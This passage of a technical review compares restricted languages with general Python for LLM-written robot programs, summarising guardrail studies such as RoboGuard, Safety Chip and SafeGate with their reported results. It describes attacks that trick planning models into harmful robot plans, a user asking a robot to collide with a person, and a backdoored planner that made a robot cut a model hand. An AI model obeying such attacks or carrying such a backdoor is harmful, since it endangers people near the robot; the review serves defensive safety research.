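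The commands also limited how well the model could respond to a warning. When the arm moved too fast, the model kept adjusting the argument of `reduce_speed` until the warning disappeared and never tried a different path. Neither the critics nor the rules in the prompt reliably removed the places where the arm could trap a hand, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to the small set of commands.

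RoboGuard checks rules at the higher level. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it for robots whose plans consist of named calls. One of its rules is:

```
G ¬ goto(person_1)
```

This rule forbids the robot from choosing the person as its destination but doesn't restrict its route, so the robot could still pass very close to the person on its way to the next room. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable when safety depends on continuous motion, and suggest using another formal language then.

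### Getting from English to a rule

Few robot owners can write temporal logic. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues let them start with rules in English. GPT-4 translates each rule into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the result. The software combines the formulas into one automaton and tests each action the planning model proposes against it. If the automaton doesn't permit an action, the robot doesn't carry it out, and the model receives an explanation and proposes another.

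The experiments used simulated homes, with between one and five rules at a time. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the robot could enter rooms, and the other included objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. These are the shares of runs in which the robot broke no rule:

| Method | Rules about rooms | Rules about rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 56% |
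| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 54% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, translations unchecked | 84% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, translations checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

The expert's check brought the last improvement and also helped the robot finish its tasks. The robot completed 76% of the tasks in the first set and 88% in the second with unchecked translations, compared with 98% in both after the check. A mistranslated rule can forbid something the task requires, as well as permit something the user wanted to rule out. The researchers cite an earlier finding that even experts can check a formula more easily than write one, so the expert has less work to do than without the model.

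On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, the Safety Chip followed all the rules in every run, compared with 55% of runs for *Code as Policies* and 34% when the rules were in the prompt. With more than five rules, *Code as Policies* followed them all in 40% of runs, and the prompt method broke at least one in every run. The expert had already approved the rules, and the researchers assumed that no mechanical failures would occur.

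These results support using a monitor, but they don't show that Python is harder to monitor. *Code as Policies* ran without a monitor because the researchers considered it hard to return feedback to a model that writes a whole program. Engineers could put the automaton inside the robot functions, as with the speed limit, and have a forbidden call raise an error. The harness could then pass the error to the model, which would rewrite the rest of the program.

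RoboGuard reduces the work further, because its designers wrote only three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. A separate language model applies them to a map of what the robot has detected so far. If the map contains a person, the model writes a rule against `goto(person_1)`. In one run on a real robot, the user asked it to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so no specific rule stopped the robot from exploring. When the robot detected somebody, RoboGuard wrote the rule and blocked the next step.

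The tests used attacks that trick the planning model into harmful behaviour. In simulation, one attack made the robot carry out harmful plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and all the harmless tasks still went ahead. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the share of harmful plans carried out rose to 5.2%. The model that writes the rules never receives the user's prompt, which makes it harder to trick. In tests on one office building, removing this model's step-by-step reasoning about the rules raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%.

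RoboGuard always enforces the formulas it has written, but their quality depends on the map and the model's interpretation of the general rules. If the cameras miss a person, the robot has no rule about that person.

SafeGate, the command filter mentioned earlier, combines rules written by people with a model's search for hazards. Obi and colleagues have the model look for four kinds of hazard in each of three areas, which are the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. Software matches each hazard to a template written by people. A fixed procedure then accepts the command, rejects it or requests more information. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and prompts the user to create a template if a hazard has none.

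For an accepted command, the templates supply a contract with three parts. The examples here are invented for the bottle task:

| Part of the contract | When the software checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Before a particular action | Nobody is within a metre when `pick` starts |
| Invariant | After every action | The crate never holds drinks and cleaning products together |
| Abort condition | Before and after every action | A person is touching the arm |

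SafeGate checks the contract before the run by stepping through the plan and updating a record of where everything would be, then checks the same contract during the run. Both checks happen between actions. If `pick` takes 12 seconds, SafeGate won't detect a person who approaches after the first second until the action ends, so the speed rule would still need a monitor inside the primitive.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decision about each command on 230 tasks they wrote themselves. They compared it with two language models given a prompt and with two systems based on logical constraints, RoboGuard and SELP.

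| Method | Safe commands accepted, of 83 | Unsafe commands accepted, of 100 | Ambiguous commands on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate was the only method that accepted more than 90% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. It did less well on the ambiguous commands (last column), where it should have asked for more information but usually made a decision without asking. RoboGuard's result is not comparable with its published figures, because it was built to check a plan against a map and this test applied it to commands that had no plan yet. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts and the run-time checks on a real robot, but report only qualitative results for them.

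### Valid, but with the wrong meaning

The systems above use rules about behaviour. Engineers can also write rules about the form of a program. These are much easier to get right, but a program can obey all of them and still do the wrong thing.

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) calls such rules a "contract". The contract lists the robot's skills, the type of each argument and the operators that a behaviour tree may contain. A coding agent requests the contract from the robot and submits a tree, which the robot runs only if it conforms to the contract. The contract can also include templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn until the robot finds the object.

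This is the system mentioned earlier, in which templates raised a small model's successes from 30 to 50 out of 60 simulated tasks. The templates did little for the form of the trees that this model, Gemma4:31b, wrote: 51 conformed at the first attempt without them and 54 with them. Most of the improvement came from trees that conformed but didn't do the job:

| Result with Gemma4:31b | Without templates | With templates |
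|---|---|---|
| No valid tree | 5 | 6 |
| Valid tree, failed during the run | 22 | 3 |
| Valid tree, finished without reaching the goal | 3 | 1 |
| Success | 30 | 50 |

A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 56 tasks without templates and 58 with them. On 14 tasks on a real robot, templates didn't help either model.

Salfity and colleagues also gave the agents ten requests that the robot had no skills for. The agents should have refused all ten, but they refused only five to seven. When asked to call the elevator, for example, an agent might write a valid tree that drove the robot to the elevator and waited. The contract guarantees that the robot can attempt every step, but it contains no information about what the user wanted.

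The same problem arises when a model writes the goal and leaves the plan to other software. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having models translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. Earlier tests had counted a translation as correct if a planner could solve it. *Planetarium* instead compared each translation with a reference version. Its software turned both into graphs of objects and relations, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched.

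Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% were solvable, but only the 24.8% mentioned earlier were correct. So in roughly 70% of cases, a planner would have found a plan that solved a different problem. GPT-4o had no examples or extra training for this task and is now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But a planner still cannot detect them, because its only input is the translation.

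A rule can be wrong in the same way. In an example from RoboGuard, the model reasons that the robot should not block a doorway and must leave immediately if it goes there. It then writes:

```
G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬ goto(doorway_1))
```

In this formula, `goto(doorway_1)` stands for the action of driving to the doorway, not for being there. If the robot's next action is to inspect a chair from where it stands, that satisfies the formula because it is a different action, and the robot can go on blocking the door. The formula also sets no time limit, because `F` means "eventually". An engineer could find the first mistake by testing the formula on a plan with just those two actions and seeing that the plan passes. A better rule would refer to the robot's position and limit how long it may stay.

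### Harmless steps with a harmful result

An allowlist checks each command separately, but a combination of commands can cause harm. Popular Science gives an example from researchers at Binghamton University. Throwing away a cardboard box is usually harmless, but not if the robot put somebody's medication in it a few steps earlier. In the researchers' 2026 demonstration, a planner with a hidden backdoor used ordinary plan steps to make a robot cut a model hand instead of an apple. The rule about cutting only food would block that last step if the robot recognised the hand. The box example is harder to block because neither putting something in a box nor throwing a box away breaks an obvious rule.

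Engineers cannot list every dangerous sequence of steps, because a robot with 20 possible steps has 400 sequences of two steps and 8,000 of three. They can instead write a rule about the state they want to prevent, such as "no container with medication in it goes into the bin". The rule covers every sequence of steps that leads to that state. To enforce it, the monitor has to record what the robot puts where and check that record before each `discard`. The record will not include medication that was already in a container unless the robot looks inside.

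Somebody still has to think of a dangerous state before writing a rule against it. SafeGate leaves part of that work to a language model, and Obi and colleagues tested it on 30 simulated scenes. In some, no single object or action was dangerous by itself. In others, important information was missing, or the robot would finish without incident but leave something dangerous behind. SafeGate blocked all 30 commands, while RoboGuard accepted 28. Because all 30 were hazardous, a system that refused every command would also have had a perfect score.

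A monitor that only checks movements cannot catch the scenes in which the robot leaves a hazard behind. The bottle program could keep the arm within its speed limit throughout and still leave the crate in a dark hallway, where somebody may trip over it an hour later. Engineers can add a condition on the final state, such as requiring the crate to be back against the wall. A static check can confirm that the program ends with a command to put the crate there, but a sensor has to confirm that it arrived.

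## Can one system use both designs, and where is each used?

A system can use both designs by letting the model write general code at one stage and limiting it to a narrow interface at another. A coding agent might use a full programming language to develop robot functions, then be limited to calling those functions while the robot works. It might instead develop a complete program that then runs unchanged. Or the model might write Python that only calculates a plan, which software checks in a simpler form before the robot acts on it. Each arrangement keeps only some of the benefits of restriction.

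### Write the functions first, then only call them

In *RACaP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid writing code while the robot waits. They report that one round of coding in CaP-X takes 7 to 24 seconds. The resulting program also tends to mix a reusable method with coordinates that fit only one scene.

In RACaP, a coding agent works only during development, on 90 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark. It writes and improves six functions: `pickplace`, `insert`, `stack`, `push`, `articulate` for doors and drawers, and `actuate_control` for knobs and buttons. The researchers first set the order of training, from moving single objects to tasks with several steps. Earlier attempts without this order had failed because most trials went wrong too soon to show the cause. The system then groups the remaining failures, and the agent proposes one change at a time. A new version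 replaces the old one only if it solves more tasks under the same conditions. Over 596 simulated episodes, the agent made 32 proposals, and nine passed this test.

The code no longer changes at deployment. A model looks at the camera images and calls one function at a time, with arguments such as the object, the target and a small correction. In one trial, the robot had to move a bowl onto a plate and at first missed the target by 19.5 cm. Two corrected calls to `pickplace` reduced the error to 6.3 cm and then 3.2 cm. The model then switched to `push`, which left the bowl 2.0 cm from the target, close enough to count as a success.

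The researchers compared RACaP with CaP-X and with RATS, a system that can save functions from practice but still writes new code during each task. All three used GPT-5.5, and all the tests were in simulation.

| Method | Success on LIBERO-PRO, 180 trials | Median time per trial | Success on Robosuite, 35 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-X | 13.3% | 845 s | 25.7% |
| RATS after practice on LIBERO-90 | 8.3% | 954 s | 17.1% |
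| RACaP | 45.0% | 380 s | 17.1% |

RACaP had practised on tasks related to LIBERO-PRO and CaP-X had not, which probably explains part of RACaP's lead. But practice alone did not help RATS, which had succeeded in 17.8% of the LIBERO-PRO trials before practising. In 181 of the 321 failures counted after practice, RATS's new code did not match its saved functions, for example because it used the wrong arguments or data types. RACaP's fixed, typed interface prevents that kind of mismatch. The comparison does not include general Python that calls RACaP's six functions, so it can't separate the benefit of better functions from that of a narrow interface.

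On Robosuite, which uses a different robot, CaP-X solved nine trials and RACaP solved six. The difference is small, but it fits a limit of RACaP's design: the model can call only six functions and cannot write new ones. After further development on Robosuite, RACaP solved 11 trials. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could send unfamiliar failures to a separate, sandboxed coding process.

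This arrangement keeps most of the limits that a restricted language imposes. The model cannot import a library or open a file while the robot works, and the harness can refuse a call whose arguments have the wrong types. Rules about named objects are also still easy to write, because `pickplace` receives the object as an argument.

The design loses any check on the whole task before it starts. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that a typed call takes effect as soon as the model makes it, so there is no program to examine in advance. An engineer who wants the robot to put down everything it picks up would need a monitor that keeps track during the run. Somebody also has to review the six functions, which a model wrote in ordinary code. The development process chose them for solving tasks, so it would favour a new version that solved one more task by swinging the arm faster.

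The narrow interface also made it practical to use a small model. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 54 decisions made by a larger one. The small model chose each call in 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for the larger model. They present this as a demonstration of speed, not as a way to raise the success rate.

### Develop freely, then freeze the program

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) uses the language model only during development. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program and revises it after trying it on a real robot with two arms. It can also build a simulation or ask a person to guide the arms through the movement. People may reset the scene for its attempts at most ten times. The program is then frozen, but it still receives new camera images, so it can calculate a different grasp when an object has moved.

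The team tested eight frozen programs in 30 real trials each, and 221 of the 240 trials succeeded. The tasks included inserting a charger into a socket, removing a bottle cap and packing a pair of shoes. The weakest program, which packed bags of bread, succeeded in 25 of its 30 trials. Average times ranged from about one to two and a quarter minutes.

Freezing a program makes its test results easier to interpret, because every trial tests the same code. The charger program succeeded in all 30 trials, which makes a failure rate above about 10% unlikely. But 30 trials are too few to rule out rare accidents. If a program had a 1% chance of doing something dangerous on each run, there would be a 74% chance that it never happened in 30 trials.

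An engineer can also review a frozen program once, before anyone relies on it, and later compare a new version with it line by line. Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle because the engineer has to judge only one program. But the program lacks the guarantees of a small grammar, so the reviewer has to notice problems such as a loop without a limit. The ACE-CaP paper says that its programs' logic can be inspected, but it measures only success, time and the cost of development, and reports no safety review.

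The reviewer also has to examine the perception and control software that the program calls, because an update to the vision model could change what the robot does even if the program stays frozen. Bai and colleagues require skills to pass a validator for a reduced version of Python, which shows that a designer can combine unrestricted development with a restricted final program. The restriction restores some automatic checks but rules out anything the reduced language cannot express.

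A review that relies on simulation could miss serious faults. In a separate experiment on the charger task, *ACE-CaP-0* compared three ways of developing the program:

| Development | Successful real trials |
|---|---|
| On the real robot only | 26 of 30 |
| On the real robot, with simulation when the agent wanted it | 30 of 30 |
| In simulation first, then transferred to the robot | 0 of 30 |

The transferred program failed to grasp the plug because the agent had written code that relied on close-range depth measurements. The simulated depth camera provided them, but the real one had blind regions at close range. Each row comes from a single development run, and the numbers might differ in another, so the first two rows are too close to rank with any confidence. The camera difference clearly explains the total failure in the third.

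### Let Python calculate, then check the result

Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the PRoC3S*, used Python for the calculation and gave the robot only a plain list of commands. GPT-4 wrote a function that returns such a list but leaves some numbers open. For a single bottle, a simplified version might look like this:

```python
def plan(state, dx, dy):
    x, y, z = state["crate"].position
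    return [("pick", state["bottle"].position),
            ("place", (x + dx, y + dy, z))]

ranges = {"dx": (-0.15, 0.15), "dy": (-0.15, 0.15)}
```

The numbers `dx` and `dy` determine how far from the middle of the crate the bottle goes, in metres. The system, PRoC3S, then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws values for the open numbers from the ranges and runs the function, which returns a list of commands.
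2. It carries out the list in a physics simulator and tests each step against constraints that the user has defined. These cover the arm's reach, collisions, stable grasps and stable placement.
3. If a step violates a constraint, it draws new values and tries again, up to 1,000 times for most tasks.
4. If nothing works, it tells the model which violations were most common and at which step, and the model writes a new function.

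The model is not given the constraints when it writes its first function. In one example, it had to put a green block in a bowl, but an orange block lay on top of the green one. Every attempt to pick up the green block ended in a simulated collision. After this feedback, the model wrote a function that first moved the orange block aside.

PRoC3S avoids having to analyse Python. The function may contain any loop or library call, but it finishes before the robot moves, so the simulator only has to test the list the function returned. That is much easier than proving something about every list it could return. The Python still needs a sandbox and a time limit while it runs.

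Curtis and colleagues tested several methods on ten simulated tasks, with ten runs each. These averages are calculated from their published results:

| Method | How it chooses the numbers | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| *Code as Policies* | The model's program calculates them once | 22% |
| LLM³ | The model writes them directly and revises them after feedback | 32% |
| PRoC3S without feedback to the model | Sampling and constraint checks | 46% |
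| PRoC3S | Sampling, constraint checks and feedback | 73% |

Even without feedback to the model, the sampling and checks doubled the success rate of *Code as Policies*. On a real arm, PRoC3S succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. In one of the six failures, it found no plan in time. In the other five, the plan had passed every check in simulation, but three runs failed at a grasp and two ended in a collision, which the constraints were supposed to prevent. Curtis and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that it will find a plan or that a plan it finds will be sound.

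So the remaining benefit is a check on the complete list of movements before the first one begins. The robot carried out each list without looking again and therefore lost the ability to react to changes, such as a person walking up to the table. A reviewer has to examine the simulator and the constraints. The constraints also do not cover the purpose of the task, and the researchers judged for themselves whether each result matched the instruction.

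People write these constraints, so a model's misunderstanding cannot alter them. *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (2025) instead has the model write code that both plans the task and checks the plan. Engineers no longer have to design a planner for each task, but the same misunderstanding can affect both the planning and the checking, as it can with NeSyRo's program and specification.

### Turn Python into a behaviour tree

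*Code-BT* (2025) also puts a simpler form between the model's Python and the robot, in this case a behaviour tree. The model chooses functions from a library and combines them in nested `if` statements that return true or false. Software checks the format and returns any errors to the model. Here is a small example, written for illustration:

```python
def have_bottle():
    if not holding_bottle():
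        if not pick_bottle():
            return False
        else:
            return True
    else:
        return True
```

A parser reads the syntax tree and converts these lines into a Fallback node:

```xml
<Fallback>
  <HoldingBottle/>
  <PickBottle/>
</Fallback>
```

If the gripper already holds a bottle, the first child succeeds and the robot does nothing. Otherwise it tries to pick one up. Nested `if` statements without `not` become a Sequence in the same way.

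A Code-BT program looks like Python, but its rules allow no loops or arithmetic, so it is a restricted language. The tree therefore keeps the benefits of a small language, since software can compare its nodes with a list of permitted actions and a model checker could search its states. PRoC3S can do geometry in Python before it produces a list of actions, whereas a Code-BT program has no such calculations. An engineer still has to examine the converter and the functions behind the nodes. Examining the functions can be a large job, as in Playful, where Berenz and colleagues' agent also wrote the Python behind the nodes.

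Zhang, Li and colleagues tested Code-BT on 24 household tasks. With GPT-4o, 20 of the trees passed, compared with 16 for the best alternative method. With Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 19 and 12. Only 13 passed when GPT-4o, rather than the parser, converted its code into trees. These results are weak evidence about real robots because a simulator based on a language model decided whether each tree passed, and the library functions had names and descriptions but no working robot code.

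### Reasons for the choice in practice

The real-robot tests of ACE-CaP-0 and PRoC3S used research arms, and people could reset the scene and watch the results. General code suits that setting because the robot works in a controlled space and the researchers do not know in advance which calculations a task will need.

Other systems use small languages for reasons that have little to do with safety. TypeFly uses one to keep programs short so that its drone responds sooner. In a factory, the equipment can determine the language. The German manufacturer mentioned earlier programs its robots in RAPID, so a model that edits its routines has to write RAPID, even if it would make fewer mistakes in Python.

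*LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* is a developer's account of building an AI system to control an astronomical telescope. The developer first considered a small language for taking photographs, focusing and pointing the telescope. It would have needed an interpreter, then loops, then branches, until it became a general language with fewer tools. The developer instead chose Python and restricted it at three levels, with a limited set of libraries, a check on the syntax tree and a sandbox.

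The same account suggests separate calls when each step depends on the result of the last. It suggests a stored program when someone needs to see every step before the first one takes effect, because a failure at the fourth step can be hard to recover from once the first three have changed things. By that rule, RACaP's interface would suit a robot that clears an unfamiliar table, and a frozen program or a checked list would suit one that moves chemicals between containers.

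### Are custom languages cheap now?

The telescope developer has since changed position on how much work it takes to build a language. A language model can now write the parser, validator and examples, so a team no longer has to be sure that it will use a language for years before building one. The team can make a small language for the tasks at hand and delete it if it isn't useful. The developer was responding to a July 2026 article by Unmesh Joshi, an engineer who works on distributed systems. By the developer's account, Joshi recommends that people and models first build real software together to find out which concepts a field needs, then turn the stable ones into a language. The model then translates requests into that language.

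This argument addresses the effort of writing a language, but not the problem of a language that keeps growing. Each new request can still lead to another construct, and a team that adds constructs easily may end up with an unwieldy general language sooner. The developer also recommends keeping old experimental languages out of the model's prompt, where they would interfere with the current one.

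The main reply is that somebody has to check a language that a model wrote. Suppose a model writes the interpreter for the toy language, and its version of `try` counts only successful grasps towards the limit. Every program would still parse, and every static check would still report a maximum of 36 grasps, but the robot could go on trying to grasp a slippery bottle indefinitely. Tests written by the same model might not reveal the error, and the telescope developer warns of a similar problem with models that test their own programs.

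Supporters of custom languages can answer that an interpreter needs a thorough check only when it changes, while every new Python program needs its own. Engineers can also test a parser on thousands of programs without a robot. Whether this pays depends on how many programs the language will serve:

```
programs needed = (hours to write the language + hours to check it)
                  / hours of review saved per program
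```

Writing a small language faster helps only up to a point, because the language still has to be checked. As an invented example, suppose that writing the language takes 80 hours and checking it takes 40. Reviewing a program takes an hour in Python and ten minutes in the small language, so each program saves 50 minutes. It then takes 144 programs to save as much time as was spent on the language. If a model reduces the writing to 5 hours, the number falls to 54. Even if the writing took no time, it would still take 48 programs to make up for the checking.

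Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robot programs in general. The programs are becoming easy to write, but trustworthy evidence about what they do is still hard to get. Models can do only part of the checking. The survey cites FailBench, which tested 13 systems that use vision-language models to judge whether a robot had completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. There is also no direct evidence yet that custom languages make models more reliable at this kind of work. The telescope account's main example is Tickloom, a language for testing distributed software, and the developer acknowledges that nobody has compared it with plain Java or JSON on the same tasks.

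With the invented figures, a laboratory with eight frozen programs, like the one behind ACE-CaP-0, would do better to review each program directly. A household robot that wrote ten new programs a day would pass 54 within a week.
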